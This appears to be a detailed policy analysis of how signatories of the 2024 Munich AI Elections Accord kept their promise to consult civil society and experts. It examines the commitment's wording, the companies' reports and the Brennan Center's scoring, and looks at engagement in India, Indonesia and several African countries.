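# The Munich Tech Accord's promise to consult global civil society on AI and elections

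## What did the companies promise, and what would count as keeping the promise?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, also called the AI Elections Accord, is a voluntary agreement among technology companies about AI-made fakes in election campaigns. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. More than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to choose their leaders that year. The Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reports that someone had already used automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice to try to keep New Hampshire voters away from a primary, and that faked audio of a candidate discussing how to rig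 the vote had spread days before Slovakia's election.

The launch group included companies whose tools can generate fakes (OpenAI, Adobe, Stability AI and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs), companies whose platforms can spread them (Meta, TikTok, Snap and X), and some that do both, such as Google and Microsoft. It also included companies less directly connected to the problem, such as the chip designer Arm. Seven more joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. They brought the total to the 27 listed in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not among the launch signatories.

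*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) targets "Deceptive AI Election Content", which it defines as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The definition excludes written text, as well as models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The signatories promised to act "in line with their own policies and practices", and the steps they promised ran "through 2024".

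The eight steps are to develop technology against such content, assess AI models for the risk of it, seek to detect it, seek to address it appropriately, share best practices across the industry, tell the public how the companies handle it, continue engaging with civil society and experts, and support public awareness.

### The wording of Commitment 7

The seventh promise, to engage with civil society and experts, is one sentence long. Almost every phrase in it has a more demanding and a less demanding reading.

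Commitment 7 begins with "continuing to engage". A company that already talked to outside groups before February 2024 only had to keep doing so. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, described the accord as largely an outline of work already under way, and Commitment 7 fits that description well. A company with no such contacts literally had nothing to continue, though the sensible reading is that it had to start. The signatories did not record whom each of them was already consulting, so an outsider cannot tell from the accord whether a company later maintained, widened or cut back its contacts. "Engage" is even looser, because it could mean a standing advisory board or a single phone call.

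The companies promised to consult "a diverse set of global civil society organizations", along with academics and other experts. Civil society organisations are independent of government and business, and include rights groups, election monitors and non-profit fact-checkers. "Global" might mean that each organisation works internationally, or that the set includes organisations from many parts of the world. Under the first reading, a rights group with its head office in New York and projects on five continents is global, so a company could arguably satisfy the wording by consulting only US-based groups. "Diverse" rules out relying on one partner, but the text does not specify whether the organisations should differ in region, language, expertise or political outlook.

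The commitment also covers "other relevant subject matter experts", and each company judges relevance for itself. It is unclear whether these experts include election authorities, the public bodies that run a country's elections. Election authorities are part of the state, not civil society, but their staff are experts on when, where and how people vote, and the accord's definition includes false information on those points. On the other hand, the signatories referred to "government leadership" elsewhere in the text but left governments out of this sentence. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, added "governments" when it paraphrased the commitment in its later scoring grid.

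The accord promises engagement "through established channels or events", so the companies did not have to create a new forum, and a conference panel may satisfy the promise as well as a standing committee. Established channels exist where a company already has staff, partners and commercial interests, so a fact-checker in a country the company has neglected may have no channel to use. When the accord's term was ending, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) urged companies to go further and create formal channels such as safety advisory councils. As a reason to consult locally, it said that civil society and experts are often best placed to identify risks in the countries where the companies operate.

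The most demanding part of the promise is its stated purpose. Companies engage "in order to inform the companies' understanding of the global risk landscape", so information has to pass from the outsiders to the companies. The wording also implies consulting people in more than one place, since a company can hardly learn about risk around the world from experts in one capital. But outsiders cannot directly observe what a company understands.

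The signatories described this learning "as part of the independent development" of their technologies, tools and initiatives. "Independent" means that each company makes its own decisions and can reject the advice it hears. But "as part of" ties the consultation to development, so a courtesy meeting run by a public affairs department would fit the wording poorly if it had no link to the people who build products or write rules.

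The accord does not specify how many meetings companies must hold, or in which countries or languages. It does not require them to act on the advice they receive or to publish what was said. Commitment 6, on transparency, mentions informing the public about actions taken under the accord only as one example of what a company might do.

Commitment 7 is still firmer than its neighbours in one respect, because its wording is not softened as theirs is. The companies promised only to be "seeking to" detect and address fakes, and the list of measures under Commitment 8 opens with "for instance". The difference mattered to the Brennan Center, which explains in the appendix to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that it applied more scrutiny where the accord's language was binding.

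### Four tests

The wording yields four tests for any consultation that a company reports.

1. Who: did the company engage civil society organisations, academics or other relevant experts?
2. Where: did those people and groups come from a range of countries, or know conditions there at first hand?
3. Direction: did information flow to the company?
4. Use: did that information inform a tool or a policy?

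Policies count under the use test because adopting and publishing them is among the steps the accord describes. "Inform" is weaker than "change", so a company that weighed a suggestion and rejected it for stated reasons would pass.

Suppose a company sends staff to one South American country before an election. They train two hundred journalists to recognise cloned voices and give them a guide, but ask them nothing. The company does reasonably well on the who test, since reporters who cover elections are relevant experts. It makes a start on the where test by reaching one country. It fails the direction test because information went only from the company to the journalists. It can't pass the use test either, because it received no input to use.

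Now suppose the trainers spend the last hour asking the journalists which fakes they encounter. The journalists describe short voice messages in an indigenous language that the company's detection software cannot handle. The trainers tell the engineers, who add the language or record why they cannot. The visit costs almost the same, and the company now meets the criteria of direction and use as well. An outsider who read only "we trained two hundred journalists" in a company report could not tell which kind of visit had taken place.

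### A loose reading and a strict one

How hard the tests are to pass depends on how strictly one reads the sentence. On a loose reading, election officials count as experts, existing partnerships are enough, and a company can keep its promise by continuing what it already does. The words "continuing", "established" and "independent" all favour this reading. So does a comment by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who told O'Brien and Swenson that the accord was not an attempt "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". Consultation is also not among the accord's seven stated goals, which suggests that the drafters saw it as a way to support other work.

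On the strict reading, the companies promised to listen to independent groups around the world. The strongest support for this reading is the statement of purpose, which would be pointless if a company could keep the commitment without learning anything. The preamble gives mixed support. In it, the signatories acknowledged the importance of "inclusive opportunities to listen" and named scholars and civil society among those to be heard, but they also named businesses and parties from across the political spectrum, which are hardly the independent groups that the strict reading requires.

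| Test | Enough on the loose reading | Needed on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any relevant expert, including election authorities | Independent groups and scholars |
| Where | Organisations with international reach | Groups from many regions |
| Direction | Regular contact of any kind | The company asks and listens |
| Use | General awareness inside the company | A traceable link to a tool or policy |

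Neither reading is stronger on every row. The text gives companies real freedom to choose whom they meet and in what setting, so faulting a company for having no advisory council asks for more than it promised. The strict reading is much stronger on direction, because the signatories stated the purpose of the engagement. The use test falls between these cases, because the sentence links consultation to development but does not require anyone to document the link.

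Many readers never saw the commitment's stated purpose, which determines what would count as keeping it. The Munich Security Conference (2024) left the purpose out on its launch page, shortening the commitment to engaging with "a diverse set of global civil society organizations, academics". The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) said that companies had pledged to work with civil society and experts "to refine their strategies", which is more than the signatories wrote.

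### Learning from others and educating the public

Commitment 8 is easy to confuse with Commitment 7, since both can involve the same organisations. Under Commitment 8 the companies promised to support public awareness and resilience, for instance by running education campaigns, offering tools that give users context, or "otherwise supporting the work of organizations and communities" that respond to the risks. The company provides knowledge, money or software under Commitment 8, whereas under Commitment 7 it learns from others. A grant to a fact-checking group therefore belongs under Commitment 8, as does the first version of the invented training course. Either could also serve Commitment 7 if the company learned something from it.

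When companies reported on their work, they often did not separate consultation from other activities. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a web page on which signatories described their work up to September 2024, Google answered Commitments 5 to 7 together, listing industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, its support for a fund for fact-checkers, and media literacy efforts. Microsoft made the distinction more carefully. In May 2024 it launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for AI education with OpenAI. In an email that the Brennan Center (2025) published, a Microsoft official linked the resulting grants to the company's commitments on "transparency and societal resilience" and did not present them as consultation.

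Outsiders encouraged the confusion. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* (2024) described Commitment 7 as a promise of "partnering" with civil society. Its examples included Google's arrangement with the non-profit Democracy Works, which supplied accurate voting information for search results. This arrangement helps voters, but Google learns little about risk from it.

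On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, sent signatories a letter that also focused on the help they gave to others. His office reproduced its nine questions in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked what resources each company had provided to independent media and civil society organisations, and how it had engaged with candidates and election officials. He did not ask what any company had learned from civil society, so a company could answer him faithfully without reporting it.

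### Civil society at the launch

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closest to the strict reading among the executives who spoke for the accord in February 2024. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), he wrote that the seventh commitment "obliges the tech sector" to keep engaging with outside groups. He called these groups' role in protecting democracy indispensable, admitted that the conversations can be challenging, and said that people who truly listen to differing views almost always learn something new. He treated public awareness separately, as the subject of the final commitment.

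Others described civil society as a partner in a common effort and said little about advice. Clegg said industry, government and civil society would need to work together. OpenAI's Anna Makanju looked forward to working with "civil society leaders and governments around the world", and TikTok's Theo Bertram mentioned media literacy partnerships with experts, which fit better under Commitment 8. In Washington, *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham* (2024) backed the accord and counted civic groups among those sharing responsibility for protecting the public.

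The first critics hardly mentioned consultation. Nicole Gill of the advocacy group Accountable Tech (2024) wanted AI content labeled immediately. In Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, Lisa Gilbert welcomed the companies' move but said that self-policing was not enough without laws. Nora Benavidez came closest to the subject in Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), objecting that the signatories had not committed to hiring teams who work in local languages. She argued that moderation fails without a local understanding of what users around the world are seeing. Consultation under Commitment 7 could have provided some of that understanding, but she asked for staff, who would be available every day.

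*Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, defended the accord. It argued that there was no time for binding global rules before the year's elections, and that complaints about vagueness were valid but beside the point. Firms without the staff or research to build new defences in time could "at minimum" exchange best practice, be open about what they did, and engage with stakeholders and the public. On this view, consultation was among the easiest parts of the accord to honour, so a company that neglected it has little excuse.

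The Brennan Center (2024) called the pledges unenforceable and noted that the accord contained no benchmarks or reporting requirement. It asked each company to publish a report at least once a month covering, among other things, how the company had engaged with civil society organisations, academics and other experts. No signatory had promised to publish such reports.

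## Whom did the companies say they consulted, and how were their reports judged?

The signatories had three chances to report on their work. In letters dated 14 May 2024, Senator Warner asked for answers within ten days, and his office published the replies in August. The accord's website carried a progress update in September. In December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 signatories and asked them to address each commitment.

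### Three rounds of reporting

Senator Mark Warner's office listed 26 recipients of the May letter, every accord signatory except ZEFR. TikTok answered by the deadline, OpenAI five days late and Meta on 11 June. The office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) lists 20 replies and names four companies that sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Microsoft's letter also covered its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, so the replies covered 22 of the 26 companies, or 85 percent, the same share the Brennan Center gives. The news site MeriTalk (2024) counted 19 replies, leaving out ElevenLabs, which apparently answered a day after the other replies became public.

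Fourteen companies, or 52 percent of the signatories, have entries in the progress update on the AI Elections Accord website: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, GitHub, Google, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, TikTok and Truepic. The Brennan Center wrote that less than half of the companies had submitted an update or answered its own request. This is correct for the request, which drew 12 replies (44 percent), but not for the website, where the Brennan Center itself scored the same 14 entries. Timing may explain the difference. An earlier copy of the page, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* (2024), has no ElevenLabs entry between Anthropic's and GitHub's. If the other entries were the same, the page then held 13, just under half.

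The December request went out a week before Christmas, with a deadline of 16 January 2025. Several of the emails the Brennan Center published went to press offices, whose staff may know little about a company's meetings with election monitors. For companies that had also signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023, one message covered both sets of promises.

Six signatories reported in all three rounds: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. NetApp and ZEFR never reported, although ZEFR had only two opportunities.

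### Engagement in which outsiders advised the company

TikTok described the clearest case of independent people advising a signatory. In its entry for the AI Elections Accord, it said it had formed a US Elections Integrity Advisory Group of experts in AI, elections, hate, violent extremism and voter protection, and met them regularly to "tap into insights from outside of TikTok". A standing group like this does well on the direction test because its job is to advise the company. TikTok did not name the members or their organisations, and the group dealt only with the United States.

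In OpenAI's reply to Warner, Makanju (2024) wrote that the company had organised several roundtables with civil society and academics to discuss election preparation and risks. Commitment 7 names both these groups and this subject. But Makanju did not give dates or places, name participants, or describe any advice that came out of the meetings. The letter mentions only policymakers and election officials in its account of work outside the United States.

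Makanju also said that OpenAI had invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply to test a tool that detects images made with its DALL·E 3 model. The testers' experience would help OpenAI learn when the tool worked and where it failed. This tied outside knowledge more closely to a particular product than the roundtables did, but it addressed a narrower question than election risk around the world.

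According to the Brennan Center, ElevenLabs told Warner that it was working in the United States and the United Kingdom with civil society organisations and universities on its rules about prohibited content and uses. Helping to write a company's rules is a strong form of consultation. Meta (2024) made a broader but less detailed claim that it had collaborated with "global experts" from technical, legal, civic and academic backgrounds to inform its policies. It did not name any of them in that passage.

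Snap's contacts with civil society are harder to classify. In April 2024 more than 200 civil society organisations, researchers and journalists wrote to the large platforms to ask them to do more to protect elections. Snap replied publicly in *Sharing our response to Civil Society Groups on election integrity* (2024), which describes its existing safeguards under five headings of its own. A company can learn what outside groups want from such an exchange, but it is closer to correspondence than to consultation. Snap also wrote that it routinely sought advice and research from civil society, and that many of the letter's signatories were already partners.

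Free Press' *Civil-Society Leaders Assess Big Tech Election-Integrity Efforts in Momentous Election Year* (2024) reports that the coalition wrote to 12 platforms and only eight responded. The four that did not included X, which Free Press called Twitter, and Amazon's Twitch.

Snap gave one example of joint work, the Voluntary Election Integrity Guidelines for Technology Companies, which it said it had helped shape alongside civil society, election authorities and other companies. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a non-profit that assists election authorities, developed the guidelines. IFES's *Support for the Election Integrity Guidelines* collects endorsements from election officials. One of them, Oleh Didenko, the chair of Ukraine's election commission, wanted platforms of every size to commit to working with electoral bodies and civil society. Drafting guidelines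 together gives independent groups a real chance to influence companies, but Snap did not say what each side contributed.

### Memberships, training and reporting channels

Many companies cited organizations they belonged to. Adobe co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for recording the origin and editing history of pictures and videos. Amazon and Google sit on its steering committee. Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and to the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and civil society groups.

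Whether membership involves outside advice depends on the body. In the Frontier Model Forum, a company mainly meets its competitors, which fits Commitment 5, on sharing practices across the industry. The Partnership on AI does include independent groups. Adobe gave the most specific evidence for a standards body. It told the AI Elections Accord that a civil society organisation leads the C2PA's working group on threats and harms, so that organisation can influence the standard and, through it, Adobe's products. Adobe did not name the organisation or mention any change it had asked for.

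The companies also reported training they gave to others, which belongs under Commitment 8. X's reply dealt mostly with officials and with the site's system of user-written notes. Fernández (2024), who signed it for X, wrote that the company had held webinars for US election officials and offered its partner organisations in the EU "refresher training on our safety tools". Meta was training European fact-checkers to recognise AI-made media. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for "political stakeholders".

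Reporting channels carry information the other way, from outsiders to the companies, but one post at a time. TikTok (2024) told Warner that more than 250 organisations could flag harmful posts through a special channel, and that 18 accredited fact-checking organisations assessed content for it in more than 50 languages. Microsoft opened a portal where candidates, campaigns and election authorities could report fakes of themselves. A company could learn a good deal about risk by studying such reports for patterns, but would learn little if it only removed the posts.

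### How Warner and the Brennan Center judged the reports

In a statement his office released with the companies' replies, Senator Mark Warner wrote that the companies had given "little indication of detailed and sustained efforts" to work with local newsrooms, civic bodies and election offices. He credited the leading firms with extensive contact with national lawmakers and regulators, but said that the technology's failures required lasting relationships with local institutions. He was mainly concerned with equipping those institutions.

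The Brennan Center went further and scored every signatory on every commitment. It gave each company three ratings per commitment, one for each round of reporting, and used the best of the three as the composite score. A company received "met" if its claims covered the full breadth of the commitment and included ample specific actions, and "partially met" if it cited broad initiatives without enough detail. It received "not met" if it sent no report or didn't address the commitment in its report. The reviewers assumed good faith and did not check any claim against outside information.

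On Commitment 7 the composite scores divide as follows. The totals are a count of the individual ratings in the Brennan Center table.

| Composite score | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap, TrueMedia, Truepic | 10 |
| Partially met | Anthropic, Arm, Inflection, Intuit, LG AI Research, McAfee, Meta, Stability AI, TikTok, X | 10 |
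| Not met or nothing reported | Gen, GitHub, LinkedIn, NetApp, Nota, Trend Micro, ZEFR | 7 |

None of the seven companies in the bottom row reported consulting civil society. NetApp and ZEFR sent nothing, while Gen, GitHub, LinkedIn and Nota reported only on other matters. Only Trend Micro discussed civil society, telling Warner that it had made no resources specifically for such groups because its business was cybersecurity. Some of the seven may have consulted people without reporting it.

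Scoring each signatory on the best of three reports was generous. It also meant that the consultation scores depend almost entirely on replies to Warner written by early August 2024, nearly five months before the accord's term ended. Those replies answered questions that did not ask whom the companies had consulted. Of the 20 signatories that scored "met" or "partially met", 19 had already earned that rating with their reply to Warner, and no later report raised their scores. The exception is Inflection, which had not replied to him.

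### What the scoring left out

In judging whom the companies had consulted, the Brennan Center also counted governments, which made the standard easier to meet. McAfee reported research and contacts with two US security agencies, and was rated "partially met" even though the reviewers noted no specific work with civil society or academia. LG AI Research received the same rating for taking part in South Korean government forums and planning an ethics course with UNESCO.

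The scoring grid repeated the accord's phrase about the "global risk landscape", but it had no criterion for how many countries or regions a company had reached. A company could earn full marks by consulting only people in its own country, or only officials. The scoring also gave little weight to whether a company had learned from the people it consulted. Microsoft earned "met" for an email to the Brennan Center about training it had funded for journalists and fact-checkers or given to political parties, though the email didn't mention anything Microsoft had learned.

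The reviewers also treated similar evidence differently. Intuit and IBM both cited work with the US standards institute NIST. The reviewers rated Intuit "partially met", commenting that its efforts were less robust than other companies'. They rated IBM "met"; it had also cited an AI industry alliance and an ethics laboratory it had founded with a university. Adobe's letter to Warner received "met" too, although the reviewers noted that Adobe had named no specific collaborators and that its engagement was indirect. They found a sentence in Google's progress entry about supporting "numerous civil society, research, and media literacy efforts" too vague for full marks on public education, but the same sentence helped Google receive "met" on consultation.

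The double request in December caused another problem, because Google and Inflection wrote mainly about the White House commitments. For the accord, Google referred the reviewers to its September entry, but the Brennan Center also counted items from the White House list, such as a $10 million fund for AI safety research, towards Google's rating on Commitment 7. Inflection answered only the White House commitments and did not mention elections, yet its email contained one of the closest matches to the wording of Commitment 7 in any company's report. The company said it invited experts in ethics, law and policy to speak to its staff, and that these conversations "feed directly into" its policymaking and technical work. The Brennan Center rated the commitment "partially met" because Inflection gave no reference for the claim.

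### Amazon's "met" and TikTok's "partially met"

Amazon's score is based on one item. According to the Brennan Center, the company told Warner about its work with the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the G7 cooperates with three intergovernmental bodies, the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The reviewers did not record any independent group that Amazon had consulted or anything the company had learned. In a later email, Amazon mentioned a program for outside researchers to report security flaws, which earned only "partially met".

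There is a case for the higher rating, because the Global Challenge, an international project against AI deception, is an established channel and experts presumably take part in it. But the reviewers rejected the same kind of evidence on Commitment 5, where they rated Amazon "partially met" because it had described nothing "beyond being a member or participant".

TikTok received "partially met" three times. After its letter to Warner, the Brennan Center's reviewers wrote that the company had not described specific actions with academics, civil society or experts. But TikTok had named WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, as a source of expert guidance for a series of videos, and had described its 18 fact-checking partners. It had also promised to follow alerts from fact-checkers and civil society about AI-made content spreading on other sites, which is fairly direct information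 about risk. The reviewers had noted the fact-checkers and WITNESS, but under other commitments.

In judging the September update, the reviewers objected that it was unclear whether the advisory group's members were "internal or external experts", though TikTok had answered that question in its entry by referring to insights from outside the company. In its email to the Brennan Center, TikTok mentioned the group again, and a second advisory council that it said had helped tighten its policies. This time the reviewers wanted civil society work that dealt with deceptive AI election content and went beyond raising public awareness.

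The ratings of TikTok and Amazon are inconsistent. A strict standard could justify TikTok's score, because the company did not identify the group's members, which meant outsiders could not tell whether they were independent, and a US group does little to meet the test of where companies consulted. But Amazon should not have passed under that standard either. TikTok described regular meetings with outside experts on elections and AI, which should have been enough under the standard applied to Amazon. Swapping the two ratings would not change the totals of ten, ten and seven.

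## How far did the engagement reach in India, Indonesia and Africa?

The Brennan Center did not consider geography when it scored the companies, so the best starting point is the places the companies named themselves. In the September 2024 progress update on the AI Elections Accord website, 14 companies together named only four countries outside the United States and Europe: India, Mexico, South Africa and Venezuela. None of the companies described asking local civil society organisations in those countries for advice.

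The companies did more abroad than they reported in the update. Six projects have enough public documentation to compare on the four tests of who, where, direction and use.

| Project | Who | Where | Direction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti fact-checking collective (Google) | Fact-checkers and publishers | India | No advice to Google reported | None reported |
| Deepfakes Analysis Unit (Meta) | Fact-checkers | India | Unit alerted ElevenLabs to misuse | ElevenLabs banned users |
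| Framework of Cooperation (Google, Meta, TikTok) | Media watchdog and election authority | South Africa | Vetted complaints, working group | Priority review of single posts |
| Political briefings (Microsoft) | Parties, candidates and campaigns | 23 countries | From Microsoft to participants | None reported |
| AI for Electoral Actors workshops (Microsoft, OpenAI) | Election authorities and civil society | Five host cities planned | Participants informed the organiser | None reported |
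| Election observation (Truepic) | US-based observers | Venezuela | From Truepic to observers | None reported |

Most of these projects involved relevant people in places the companies might otherwise have neglected, but there is much less evidence that the companies learned from them.

### Civil society at home, officials abroad

Anthropic comes closest to a pattern of consulting civil society at home and officials abroad. It told the AI Elections Accord that it had been "in touch with US civil society organizations and global policymakers" and had briefed European Commission staff. Even in the United States, Anthropic seems to have given more information than it sought. It wrote in its letter to Warner, in a passage the Brennan Center reproduced, that it had contacted civil society organisations to share updates on its election work.

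Before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico and elsewhere, Anthropic tested how people might misuse its models and used the results to improve its safety systems. This work belongs under Commitment 2, on assessing models. It would also count as consultation if people from those countries had helped design the tests, but Anthropic did not mention any such help in its entry.

It is harder to tell where OpenAI consulted civil society, because Makanju did not say where the company had held its roundtables. According to the letter to Warner, OpenAI had met policymakers and election officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico "to understand election integrity risks". That purpose matches Commitment 7, although these meetings were with government officials. However, NDTV described the Indian meeting, in February 2024, as a presentation by OpenAI staff to the country's election commission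 on how the company was preventing misuse of its AI. The commissioners may well have responded with concerns of their own.

ElevenLabs does not fit the pattern, since it named the United States and the United Kingdom for governments, civil society and universities alike.

The large platforms are the clearest counter-examples. Google and Meta worked with independent fact-checkers in India, and both joined TikTok in an agreement with a South African media watchdog. One likely reason is that the platforms already had staff and partners in these countries. For example, in SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024), Indian campaigners wrote to Google in Bangalore, Meta in Gurugram and Snap in Mumbai, but to OpenAI in San Francisco.

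### India

India's general election ran from 19 April to 1 June 2024, and 642 million people voted. Google's largest reported project there was Shakti, a collective of fact-checkers and news publishers that it funded. DataLEADS, a media company in New Delhi, coordinated the work. The founding partners were the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a network of Indian fact-checkers, and the outlets The Quint, Vishvas News, Boom, Factly and Newschecker. Google said in *Partnering with news publishers and fact checkers to tackle misinformation* that the collective would give priority to publishers working in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Bengali and Marathi.

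Syed Nazakat, the head of DataLEADS, explained the system to Nyariki in an interview for the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school. Fact-checkers uploaded their articles to a shared repository every day. DataLEADS vetted each one, and newspapers and broadcasters then translated and published those they wanted, without needing their own fact-checkers. Local newsrooms also sent DataLEADS alerts about claims spreading in their areas, and DataLEADS passed these to the fact-checkers. Nazakat wrote in GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India’s National Elections* (2024) that specialists from the Indian Institutes of Technology helped with suspected deepfakes.

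Nazakat told Nyariki that the collective had produced more than 6,600 fact-checks in three months and distributed them in over 10 languages. More than 300 journalists from about 50 newsrooms took part. One member gave a similar total, over 6,000 debunks, in The Quint's *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the ‘Shakti’ of Collaboration*.

Only 2 percent of the material that Shakti checked was AI-generated. If that share applies to all 6,600 fact-checks, about 130 of them dealt with AI-generated material, the subject of the accord. *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), an analysis by the Forum on Information and Democracy with DataLEADS, attributes the low number partly to India's linguistic diversity. Deepfake tools mostly worked in English and Hindi, and a convincing regional accent was expensive to produce. *Deepfakes during elections* warns that fakes in regional languages will probably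 become more common as costs fall.

A company trying to understand risk around the world would want to know all this. Shakti also put Google in contact with people who knew the country and its languages well. But the support Google described was money and training, including lessons in its own fact-checking tools, which places the project under Commitment 8. The local alerts went to fact-checkers, and neither Google nor DataLEADS reported any advice to Google. A good opportunity for such advice came after the vote, when DataLEADS interviewed participants and collected their feedback.

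Google also worked with the Election Commission of India. Google's *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) describes showing voters the commission's instructions in English and Hindi, and linking to the commission's answers about voting machines under relevant YouTube videos. Like the arrangement with Democracy Works, this helps voters, but Google learns little about risk from it. An election authority also counts as a partner only on the loose reading.

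Meta's project with the Misinformation Combat Alliance dealt with AI fakes directly. In February 2024 the company announced a WhatsApp helpline to which people could forward suspicious audio and video. The alliance set up a Deepfakes Analysis Unit to examine what they sent. The service worked in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Meta already had 11 fact-checking partners in India. In *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (Meta, 2024), Shivnath Thukral, the company's Indian policy director, called the project "consistent with our pledge" under the accord.

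The unit ran each suspicious file through several detection tools. If at least three found signs of AI, the unit asked outside forensic experts for an analysis, published a report and sent it to the person who had forwarded the file. The unit's head, Raina, wrote in *Year of elections* (2024) that the unit had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files since March and shared its findings with 12 media organisations.

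The unit also reported misuse to ElevenLabs, which then banned a series of users who had made synthetic voices to spread misinformation. This is the clearest Indian case of information from civil society leading a signatory to act. It also shows ElevenLabs acting on reports from outside the US and the UK, although the company's own account mentioned no partners elsewhere. But the company acted against individual users, and Raina did not report any change to its tools or rules.

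Raina reported that during the election the unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos with AI-made soundtracks, many of them crude edits of real footage. Detection tools also struggled when music or background noise covered a cloned voice. Both findings could help a company decide what its detection software should handle first.

After a public discussion on 7 March 2024, two Indian digital rights groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the technology law specialist SFLC.in, wrote with a group of citizens to Google, Meta, Snap, X and OpenAI. They asked each company to identify risks specific to elections, set up an internal task force and label AI-made media, and offered to discuss the matter further. Weeks earlier, the companies had promised to seek this kind of contact themselves. The letter to OpenAI went to Makanju, whose reply to Warner in May did not mention it or any other exchange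 with Indian civil society.

### Indonesia

Indonesia held its presidential election on 14 February 2024, two days before the companies announced the accord. Google had already run a "prebunking" campaign there, which means warning people about common manipulation tactics so they recognise them later. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, mentioned the campaign in the company's reply to Warner. The campaign can't count towards the promise because it came before the accord and educated the public rather than consulting civil society.

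The accord was still in force when Indonesians voted in regional elections in November. No signatory mentioned Indonesia in the September progress update. Companies may have worked with Indonesian fact-checkers without reporting it under the accord.

### South Africa

The platforms had a poor record in Africa before 2024. Eleven days after the accord's launch, Mozilla (2024) published research by Odanga Madung on what Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X had announced before elections between 2016 and 2023. Of 197 measures tied to particular places, at least 62 percent applied only to the United States or Europe. The plans for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were similar enough that they might have come from one template. In Liberia in 2023, Meta relied on fact-checkers from outside the country. Madung counted announcements without weighting them by size, but the figures suggest that the companies had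 much to gain from local advice.

South Africa was better served than most. On 3 July 2023 its election commission signed a Framework of Cooperation with Google, Meta, TikTok and the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa (Media Monitoring Africa, 2023). The framework provides for a working group of the partners, public awareness campaigns and training for political parties. It also covers Real411, a website where anyone can report disinformation.

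The commission described the process in a statement carried in the Press Council of South Africa's *Electoral Commission partners with social media giants to combat disinformation*. A panel of experts in media law and in social and digital media considers each complaint and makes a recommendation. The commission can then refer the post to the platform, which prioritises the referral and decides under its own policies whether to remove the post, add a warning or make the post harder to find. *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, confirms that the website collected and vetted voters' complaints during the campaign.

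This arrangement does well on three of the tests. Media Monitoring Africa is independent and local, vetted complaints go to the companies, and the working group gives the watchdog a place to raise wider concerns. The evidence on the use test is weaker, because the platforms clearly promised a response only on individual posts. William Bird, the watchdog's director, told Emett (2024) that getting all three companies to agree was unusual, but he also said, "They have all the power".

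The framework cannot be a result of the accord, because it is seven months older. The companies could still fairly count it as "continuing to engage", but the commission's statement does not mention AI, and only three of the accord's signatories took part.

In 2024, Google worked with the commission to train party representatives on Google's policies and on how to report harmful content, according to Ndichu (2024) in *How Google is Supporting Election Integrity in South Africa*. Google was also funding a coalition of South African media led by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Microsoft briefed South African political parties too. Both companies were giving help, and neither reported what the South Africans had told it.

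### Ghana, Namibia, Senegal and Mozambique

Ndichu promised that Google would support six more fact-checking coalitions in Africa that year. At least two coalitions with Google funding followed. In Namibia, local media and civil society organisations joined Africa Check to examine claims before the vote on 27 November, according to the Windhoek Express' *Elections*.

In Ghana, civil society organisations launched a coalition on 8 November, about a month before the general election (MyJoyOnline, 2024). The Media Foundation for West Africa, one of the founders, named the US Embassy and the Google News Initiative as its funders. Another founder, the fact-checking organisation Dubawa, found AI-made deepfakes circulating on social media. The non-profit that runs Dubawa had opened monitoring rooms in Accra, Tamale and Kumasi, and a second MyJoyOnline article lists Meta and TikTok among its technology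 partners. Such a partnership could have given the companies early warning of new fakes, but the article does not describe what the partners exchanged.

The evidence for Senegal is only indirect. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking charity, reported that fact-checkers monitoring elections in seven African countries, including Senegal and Ghana, had used its AI tools. It developed these tools with support from Google's charitable arm. Mozambique, which voted in October, was not among the seven. No signatory mentioned Senegal, Ghana or Mozambique in the September update.

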